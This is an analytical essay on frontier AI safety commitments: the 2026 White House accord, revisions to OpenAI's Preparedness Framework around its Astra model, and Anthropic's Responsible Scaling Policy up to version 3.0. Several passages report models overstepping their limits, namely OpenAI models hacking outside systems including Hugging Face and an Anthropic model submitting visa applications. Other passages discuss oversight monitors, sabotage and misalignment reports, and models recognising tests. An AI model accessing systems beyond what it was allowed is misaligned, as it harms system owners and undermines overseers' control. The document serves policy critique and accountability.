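The White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page of text. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers. The first consists of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer wants) during training and deployment. These controls are to cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. In the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. The fourth is an independent board committee that receives reports from the teams and auditors and must ensure that the company fixes what they find.

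The internal team and the external auditor both have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If it designs a monitor to catch one in ten dangerous requests and the monitor does so, an auditor who checks only whether it operates as intended would have to approve it. An auditor might well object to such a weak design, but none of the four layers sets a minimum standard. All four are process commitments under the rewriting test, because a company could replace strong controls with weak ones and still have controls, a team, an auditor and a committee.

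The accord also leaves the auditor's independence undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover major risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would presumably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the accord does leave this gap. Desai wants the signatories to set minimum qualifications, disclose conflicts of interest and publish the methods and limits of each audit. If they adopted rules like these from an outside body, the third layer would begin to include content that a company could not rewrite by itself.

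One clause in the first layer goes beyond procedure. Companies are to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". Mascellino presents this as a duty alongside the controls, which would make it an outcome commitment that a company breaks whenever its model enters a system it should not have. In webindia123's version, the controls are partly meant to prevent such access. A break-in would then show that the controls had failed, but the company could argue that it had kept its promise by having robust controls.

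Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported in October that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. If the incident took place after the signing, it would be hard to reconcile with the stronger reading of the clause. It prompted the federal AI task force's first action. The task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, soon told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

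### Who can stop a release

The accord sets no risk thresholds and gives no one the explicit power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, because it must ensure that the company fixes any problems and might conclude that the only fix is to hold a model back. Companies are to resolve issues "promptly", but the accord does not require them to do so before launch. An executive order earlier in 2026 invited companies to submit their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies for review before release, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

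On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, people inside OpenAI had noticed the danger, and a checking team that could report it but not halt anything might have been dismissed too. The fourth layer could help because the team's reports would go to a board committee as well as to the executives who want to launch. That may be the most useful part of the accord, although it depends on directors being willing to overrule management.

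At first the accord had no dates either. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) calls the deadlines of 3 December its first firm ones. Besides the dates for auditors and internal standards, the companies agreed to have their board committees in place by 31 January 2027. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes the deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord itself "nonbinding".

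Critics of the accord wanted outside rules. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the danger. In a November letter, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, for strong security standards for autonomous agents. Such standards would specify some of what the accord leaves to the companies.

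Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, agreed with Amodei that the accord was a start. Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine. That is a real difficulty, but the accord's third layer depends on outsiders being able to examine them.

### How the balance moved between 2023 and 2026

| Pledge | What companies promise | Kind |
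|---|---|---|
| White House 2023, repeated in the Seoul preamble | Test with red teams, share information, report on models, prioritize research | Process |
| White House 2023, repeated in the Seoul preamble | Invest in security for weights, encourage reports of flaws, identify AI-generated sound and pictures | Safeguard, with no stated standard |
| Seoul I to III | Assess risks, set thresholds, describe protections | Process |
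| Seoul IV, except the last sentence | Write down a release process | Process |
| Seoul IV, last sentence | Do not develop or deploy if risks cannot stay below thresholds | Outcome, with a limit the company sets |
| Seoul V to VIII | Invest, adhere, be transparent, explain the role of outsiders | Process |
| New Delhi 2026 | Publish findings on usage, evaluate in more languages | Process |
| Accord 2026, four layers | Set up controls, a checking team, an external auditor and a board committee | Process |
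| Accord 2026, hacking clause | Ensure that models do not hack in unintended ways | Outcome, on one reading |

The share of commitments that are substantive has fallen. In 2023, three of the eight commitments concerned protections, though none came with a standard. The Seoul signatories kept those three and added a prohibition on releasing some models, along with a much larger set of procedural commitments. The accord's layers consist of monitoring and people who check the monitoring, and they do not specify any protections.

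The procedures have become stronger, however. In 2023, companies promised to have outsiders test their models and to report publicly on the results, but the text did not require senior managers to see those results before a release. Under the accord, an outsider's findings must reach a committee of the board. Companies must have such a committee by the end of January 2027, and a missed deadline is easier to identify than a failure to "prioritize" research.

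All six companies behind the accord had also signed the Seoul commitments, and the accord does not release them from them. A company could meet the accord's deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting up a committee but still break its Seoul promise by launching a model whose risks it could not bring below its own published threshold.

Outcome language has since returned in a different kind of pledge. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting between King Charles III and the industry in Scotland. According to LaCasse, developers are to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans are always to remain in control of it. LaCasse adds that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Read literally, permanent human control is a more demanding outcome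 than anything in the Seoul text, and it doesn't depend on a threshold that the company sets. But there is no test of what counts as control, so a company and its critics could disagree about whether it had kept its word.

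## How revisable and discretionary wording lets content change without a breach

Suppose a company has promised to check every request to its model for attempts to get help with weapons, and the screening turns out to be slow and expensive. The company has four options. It can keep screening, or stop and openly break the promise. It can announce a revised framework that no longer requires screening. Or it can leave the text alone and reinterpret it, perhaps by deciding that "every request" never included requests from large business customers.

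If the company cares only about cost, it will keep the safeguard when that costs less than revising the text, reinterpreting it, or openly breaching it. Open breach is usually the most expensive of these, so a company with other options will rarely choose it. When judging a promise, the cost of revising or reinterpreting the text therefore matters more than what would happen if the company broke it.

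### How far a revisable promise binds

The numbers in this example are invented. Keeping the safeguard would cost the company 40, and an open breach would cost it 100 in lawsuits, lost customers and resignations. The revision cost, meaning what the company loses in trust, staff, customers or legal position by openly weakening its framework, is 25. Because the wording is clear, a reinterpretation would fool nobody and would cost the same 100 as an open breach. The company therefore revises its framework, which leaves it 15 better off than keeping the safeguard.

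If keeping the safeguard costs only 20, the company keeps it, because every alternative costs more. The promise therefore binds the company as long as the safeguard costs less than the revision cost of 25. Below that limit the promise has value even though the company can rewrite it, but the company would be wrong to present it as a guarantee.

Vague wording weakens a promise by reducing the expected loss from reinterpreting it. Suppose the text requires screening "as appropriate", screening costs the company 20, and the company would lose 60 if outsiders noticed that it had quietly stopped. If they have a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the expected loss is only 6, so the company will stop screening. If they have an even chance, the expected loss rises to 30 and the company will continue.

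| Option (illustrative costs) | Clear wording | Vague wording, 1 in 10 chance of discovery | Vague wording, 1 in 2 chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the safeguard | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Break the promise openly | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Announce a revision | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Reinterpret the text | 100 | 6 | 30 |
| What the company does | Keeps it | Reinterprets | Keeps it |

Closer scrutiny can therefore strengthen a vague promise without a change in wording, but it can't make the promise bind beyond 25 unless it also makes open revision harder.

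Companies can't quantify most of these burdens, but OpenAI has published an estimate for one safeguard. In August 2026 it expanded a system that inspects its models' internal activity and reasoning for signs of unauthorized behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which slightly overstates it because the estimate covers only the computing that the system monitors. A month after the expansion, OpenAI took on a different burden by holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

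Neither case proves that OpenAI kept the safeguard because of a promise. One of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the company had its own reasons to want better monitoring. A safeguard that prevents an embarrassing accident benefits the company, and the comparison should count only the burden that remains after subtracting that benefit.

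A company loses almost no trust by strengthening its framework, but it could lose a great deal by weakening it in the week of a launch. Repeated revisions could reduce the loss, because readers may get used to them, or increase it, because readers may start to see a pattern.

### Discretionary wording

Discretionary wording makes a commitment easy to reinterpret because it lets the company decide later what the commitment requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to working with outside evaluators if "we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing", and even then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, tailors safeguards to each model "as appropriate". Google DeepMind commits to involving external parties "where required or appropriate".

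In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined twelve companies' frameworks. They found that most companies use phrases like these even for decisions as important as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say.

OpenAI is fairly clear about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outsiders therefore know who is responsible but don't have much of a standard for judging the decision. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised stronger requirements for what that phrase means. The review *OpenAI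 rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new text clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

Discretion can also determine whether a rule applies. Once a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before "large-scale internal deployment", but does not define "large-scale". The model that broke into Hugging Face was still being tested. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring it because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. Even if that model had reached the High level, an outsider would struggle to show that running it unmonitored violated the framework, because OpenAI could argue that a test is not a large-scale deployment.

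Outsiders can still look for gaps in what a company publishes. OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing and its reasoning for each major deployment, though it may redact or summarize them. If no outside evaluator appears in that account, a reader can ask why finding one wasn't feasible. That puts some pressure on the company but is far from proving a breach.

Promises without an escape phrase are much easier to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments the company had promised, including one for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

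### Safeguards that the company will specify later

A company can also promise safeguards before it has decided what they will be. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", but it did not describe that standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level only, and OpenAI warned readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

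This clause was tested in 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as the slowdown in development that the framework required, but the framework's word is "halt".

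On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads the clause. Read strictly, the clause required OpenAI to stop all work on Astra on 7 August, because a list of security measures in a blog post is not a Critical standard. Read leniently, it applied only once OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical, and by then OpenAI had specified the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes measures against the two dangers it says the safeguards must cover, malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself.

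The lenient reading is defensible, mainly because OpenAI can end the halt by specifying safeguards, and the clause does not set how strict they must be. Elsewhere the framework requires that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI also decides whether they do.

OpenAI specified the safeguards in its September posts, which describe what the company was doing for Astra at the time. *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's wider practice in the same way in November. The September posts apply the 2025 definition of Critical and mention no new version of the framework, where a reader in 2025 would have expected to find the safeguards. Weakening safeguards set out in the framework would count as a revision, but a company can change a practice it has only described without revising its framework, so these safeguards may be very easy to change.

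Still, the clause probably had some effect. OpenAI cited the framework to explain its August measures, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The Hugging Face break-in also gave it reason to delay, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the promise. Outsiders could follow the dates and compare the word "halt" with what the company announced, but they couldn't see which work on Astra continued in August or whether all of it met the new controls.

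### Redefined thresholds and risk categories

A company can change what triggers a safeguard without removing the safeguard itself. OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already risen to "medium" in that category. OpenAI said that the framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not fit. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies. The revision also moved nuclear and radiological risks into a new class of research categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds, and made AI self-improvement a tracked category of its own.

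Under the new criteria, a risk is tracked only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the framework therefore applies only to dangers that someone can name and measure. A danger that nobody yet knows how to measure can be a research category, but it won't delay a release as a tracked one can.

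The same revision removed a limit on releases. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model presenting more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The old and new ratings measure different things. OpenAI used to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now called flawed. It now rates what the model can do without safeguards and assesses the safeguards separately, so the same model could rate medium under the old method and high under the new one without being any more dangerous. The change did make releases harder for outsiders to check, because they could once compare a published rating with a fixed limit and now have to assess a judgment that the safeguards are sufficient.

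Redefinition can also make a framework stricter. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the April 2026 version added new capability levels, merged two risk categories and raised the security standard for misuse risks. It judged the update an improvement overall, although the framework still relied on the company's internal judgment. That same month, Meta replaced its framework with one it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* "currently focuses" on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the word "currently" allows Meta to change the list.

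Some thresholds are harder to change without notice because they refer to a fixed date. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If the comparison were with "recent" progress, the threshold would rise as research sped up, without any edit to the text. OpenAI can still change the 2024 baseline, but readers would see the edit.

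Persuasion reappeared in 2026 in OpenAI's framework for regulators, which lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks. The company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and warns that this tier "may be substantially changed over time". The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anyone tracking OpenAI's promises now has to compare successive versions of both documents, because OpenAI can remove a risk from one and keep it in the other.

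A reader can easily spot a redefinition by comparing the old and new texts. It is harder to tell whether a model below the new threshold would have crossed the old one, because only the company can rerun its tests under the old definition.

### Adjustment to what competitors do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's policy once had a similar provision. The framework that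 OpenAI wrote for regulators contains no such clause, but it leaves the Preparedness Framework in place.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI's refusal to help with a weapon protects fewer people once a rival's model gives anyone the same help. But Stelling and colleagues worry that if several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, their standards could weaken together over time.

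The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this danger. Suppose three developers whose safeguards score 10, 6 and 3 for strictness have all adopted OpenAI's clause. The developers at 10 and 6 could both drop to just above 3, but the developer at 3 could not move, because nobody is below it. The clause can therefore let careful companies fall almost to the level of the least careful one, a large decline for the company that started at 10, but it does not let the least careful one fall any lower.

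The condition about overall risk may be weaker than it looks, because a company judges each adjustment separately. Several reductions that each seem too small to matter could be significant together.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what rivals have released. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. The public would see an adjustment that OpenAI announced under the clause, but would learn of a bar lowered this way only if OpenAI mentioned it in its published reasoning. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites rivals' models to justify releasing Astra.

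### Edits without a change log

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened from one version of a framework to the next without clear justification. They point out that without a change log, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening. Readers can compare the two versions line by line if they kept the old one, but they still have to work out which edits matter and guess why the company made them.

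Google DeepMind makes it fairly easy to compare versions of its framework. It keeps a dated list of all four, published between May 2024 and April 2026. It marked the latest revision by adding the line "Updated April 17, 2026" to the post in which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had introduced the previous version. Readers need the texts themselves to find out what changed. Outside archives help if a company keeps less orderly records. AGORA, for instance, has plain-text copies of Google DeepMind's original framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) and Meta's earlier one, both since replaced.

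A change log helps readers find revisions, but the company decides how to describe them. The log of twelve changes that comes with OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the provision about less careful rivals under the heading "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although Fortune had reported it as a change of policy. OpenAI also said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational part in its work. A reader who relied on the log alone would find both edits, but might not realize that the first allowed OpenAI to lower safeguards and the second removed the terms in which it had stated its old limit on releases.

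OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework a "living document" and promises to review it at least once a year, but it doesn't promise a log of later changes. In the framework written for regulators, OpenAI does promise to publish a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. However, the company still decides which updates are material. A company with this rule could also change a safeguard on the first of the month, release a model on the tenth and explain the change on the thirtieth.

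### Telling new evidence from commercial pressure

Companies revise their frameworks because they have learned something, because the old version was getting in the way of business, or for both reasons. OpenAI's April 2025 revision combined the two. OpenAI claimed that its old way of testing safeguards was flawed, which is a claim about evidence that other researchers can check. It also adopted more automated tests to keep up with a faster pace of releases, and that pace is partly a commercial choice. The provision about rivals is openly about competition. Judging each change separately makes more sense than assigning the whole document a single motive.

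The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 looks more like a response to evidence. The company had test results from Astra and a real break-in to learn from, and the measures it announced added protections. OpenAI stressed that it was tightening its standards more broadly as models grew more capable, not simply reacting to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even so, it was rewriting its rules about two weeks before it released the model that had made the rewrite necessary. That timing alone would make even an honest revision look suspicious, though in another case timing might be the best clue that something was wrong.

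A rival's release is especially hard to classify because it is both a fact about the world and a threat to sales. A company following only the facts would raise its safeguards again if the rival withdrew its model or improved its protections, so one clue is whether the company's rule provides for this. OpenAI's clause does not mention that case.

A few records would make it much easier to tell the two motives apart:

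- The evidence itself, such as a test result or an incident report, with a date showing that it existed before anyone proposed the revision.
- A list of the models in testing at the time, and which version of the framework the company applied to each.
- The advice of the company's own safety staff, including any dissent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews every proposed change to the Preparedness Framework, but the company doesn't promise to publish its recommendation.
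- The next model's results under both the old version and the new one.

Assessing a release under both the old and new frameworks would probably be the most useful comparison, because nobody would have to guess at motives. If the old framework would have blocked the release and the new one allows it, readers can see what the revision changed and ask whether the evidence justifies it. If both lead to the same decision, commercial pressure to release that model is unlikely to explain the revision. OpenAI could do this for Astra by showing what its rewritten framework and the 2025 text would each have required in August 2026.

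## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. It was the first safety framework, so no other company has been revising one for longer. The policy page that Anthropic (2026) maintains links to every version up to 3.3 and has notes on what changed. Four versions come with a redline, a copy that marks each edit. Readers got the least help with version 3.0, the biggest change. It has no redline, which might have been unreadable anyway because the policy was completely rewritten, and its changelog entry is only two sentences long, one of which points to the announcement.

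### Version 1.0 and the promise to pause

Version 1.0 took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger safeguards at each level. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As written, this was a strong pause commitment because it covered training as well as release.

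Much of the first version was specific. Judging by what Anthropic later removed, the company had committed to testing its models every three months and devoting 1% of compute to drawing out their full abilities. It also appears to have committed to a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning while a model was still well short of the danger, and to have listed particular controls for ASL-3, then the next level up.

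### The 2024 self-review

Version 2.0 followed on 15 October 2024, together with Anthropic's review of how well it had kept to version 1.0. The company reported four lapses:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval had run out.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which had specified them.
- In some tests it left out basic techniques for getting the best from a model, such as letting the model reason step by step.
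- In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Three of these would not have been lapses under version 2.0, because Anthropic doubled the testing interval to six months, stopped specifying its tests in advance, and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Only the weak testing techniques would still have been a lapse.

Anthropic justified the changes by saying that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests, and that the science could not support a precise buffer. These are fair points, and a three-day delay hardly matters. But where Anthropic had not followed its own rules, it mostly changed the rules rather than its conduct. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

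The three-day lapse came to light because version 1.0 set a numerical interval for testing. Under a promise to test "regularly", the same delay would not have counted as a lapse.

Version 2.0 kept the pause commitment but tied it to an overall standard that Anthropic's protections had to meet, which replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 controls. Anthropic described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". This changed part of the policy from a safeguard commitment into an outcome commitment. Anthropic moved the details to the policy page, where it listed them as non-binding plans. They included filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring to catch what the filters missed, and decoy files made to look like model weights to expose intruders. Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect its less dangerous models against distillation, in which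 someone trains a cheaper model on a better one's outputs.

Some changes added requirements. Anthropic set a new threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research and began writing reports that gathered all the evidence about a model's abilities for the people deciding whether to release it.

### The insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.1 of the policy, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could greatly help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, a process commitment that is easier to keep.

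Six weeks later Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which specifies the kinds of thieves the company must be able to stop. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". From 14 May 2025, under version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop, for example, a skilled engineer trying to steal the weights for personal gain, or a less skilled employee working for a foreign government.

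Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, so it had narrowed the standard just before it first had to meet it.

Anthropic explains the change in the changelog that accompanies its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). The weapons threshold is based on the threat of large numbers of people using a model without its filters. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that only a few employees could steal them. The argument has a gap, because a single insider who posted the weights online would give everyone an unfiltered model. Anthropic may still be right that the risk is small.

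Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's controls in May 2025 would have met the old standard. If they would not have, the new text allowed the company to release Opus 4 when the old text would have required holding it back.

### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were approaching another threshold, AI R&D-4. If a model crossed it, version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, did not include this requirement.

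The timing looks bad, since Anthropic dropped a requirement just as it was losing confidence that the requirement didn't apply. In the company's favour, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Version 3.0 made reports of that general kind routine.

| Became an industry-wide recommendation, or went | Stayed, or was new |
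|---|---|
| The pause commitment, as a promise that held whatever competitors did | ASL-3 protections for models that can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons |
| Security at about RAND Security Level 4 for more dangerous models | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| The affirmative case on misalignment, now a "strong argument" that every frontier developer should make | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals |
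| Lists of required controls for future safety levels | Outside review of some Risk Reports |
| | Promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

The rewrite of the policy removed mostly substantive pledges from Anthropic's own commitments and added mostly process pledges. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent, which describes the right-hand column fairly well.

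The ASL-3 promise is the main exception. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections, with filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which were its first such filters. The promise is weaker because Anthropic defines its terms, but the early filters partly make up for this by giving outsiders something to compare later ones with.

Two of the promises about competitors can still require a delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If instead every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.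 Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival lacks strong safety measures, which is presumably when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

### What Risk Reports and the Roadmap contain

A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model and any internal models that could pose significant new risks. For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence about what its models can do, the protections in place and the risk that remains. It must also disclose any goals it has missed and noteworthy changes in its protections since the last report, and explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks.

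Except in the two situations involving competitors, no level of risk requires Anthropic to conclude that the benefits are too small. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy day to day, make the final decision. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report.

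The reports also give some protection against unannounced changes to safeguards. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must follow the description or report the deviation, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. OpenAI made no comparable promise about the safeguards it described in its posts on Astra.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, shows the level of detail. Its case about misaligned models is a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". A section on limitations lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic thinks. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment.

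Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that a reader of the public version could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets a nearly complete copy and publishes an assessment that addresses whether the omissions were reasonable. Anthropic must also arrange a public or private review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. In other cases, it promises only to "work toward" outside review.

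The Frontier Safety Roadmap is looser. Anthropic describes its goals as "not hard commitments" but public targets against which it will grade itself, and says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't reach it. The company has met several goals. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company also met a goal of finding at least as many serious ways around its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic built an automated attacker, compared its findings with those of outsiders between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

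That goal had a date and a test for success, which made it more precise than most promises in the government-brokered pledges. But Anthropic set the goal, graded it and then removed it from the Roadmap. The EconoTimes article *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a newer goal of producing a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

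### How binding the old pause was

Whether people see version 3.0 as a broken promise or a modest change depends partly on how much they think the old pause commitment was worth. Those who think it was worth little can point to the escape clause, a footnote about less careful competitors. Because of that footnote, Williams and Freund called all the old commitments conditional in principle.

But Anthropic gave outsiders a different impression. Its summary of version 2.0 described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" and did not mention an exception. In 2026 it described the old policy as a promise to keep risk acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. If Anthropic itself saw the promise as unconditional, staff and customers could reasonably have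 relied on it as unconditional too.

Anthropic ended the promise by rewriting the policy, not by using the escape clause in the footnote. It could have used the clause only if a particular competitor had behaved recklessly. It rewrote the policy because it feared that careful developers would pause while careless ones went ahead, though it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The footnote therefore mattered less than the company's ordinary power to revise its own policy.

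The old pause commitment was also weaker than it looked, because a company that can adjust its own standard will seldom have to pause for failing to meet it. The commitment applied when Anthropic lacked "adequate" safeguards, and Anthropic had relaxed its definition of adequate security in May 2025. The commitment probably had some force, since Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to do difficult work in time. Anthropic calls this a "forcing function" and says it designed the Roadmap to have the same effect.

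### Whether version 3 fits the Seoul pledge

Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed, ends by prohibiting models whose risks a company can't keep below its thresholds. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent prohibition that applies regardless of what competitors do.

Read broadly, the Seoul revision clause lets a signatory replace even that prohibition if it explains why. Anthropic published its reasons, so on this reading there is no conflict. The narrow reading is better supported and harder to satisfy. It lets a company change its thresholds but requires it to have some and not exceed them. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but when a model crosses one, the company must now complete a set of projects and reports. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic made the change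 because of competition, whereas the Seoul clause allows flexibility because the science is evolving.

Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, and that it now counts a risk as intolerable only if its model adds a lot to the risk rivals' models already pose. That would be a legitimate threshold under the Seoul text, but Anthropic would have to state it in advance, and the general instruction to weigh risks against benefits isn't a threshold.

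Anthropic could also reply that the Seoul pledge still applies, because a company's own policy cannot cancel a promise it made elsewhere. Anthropic would then break its promise only by releasing a model whose risks it had itself found intolerable. This is correct, so publishing version 3 did not in itself breach the prohibition. But the prohibition now has little practical effect, because Anthropic no longer specifies the level of risk that would trigger it. Version 3 is therefore clearly consistent with paragraph IV only on the broad reading.

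### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

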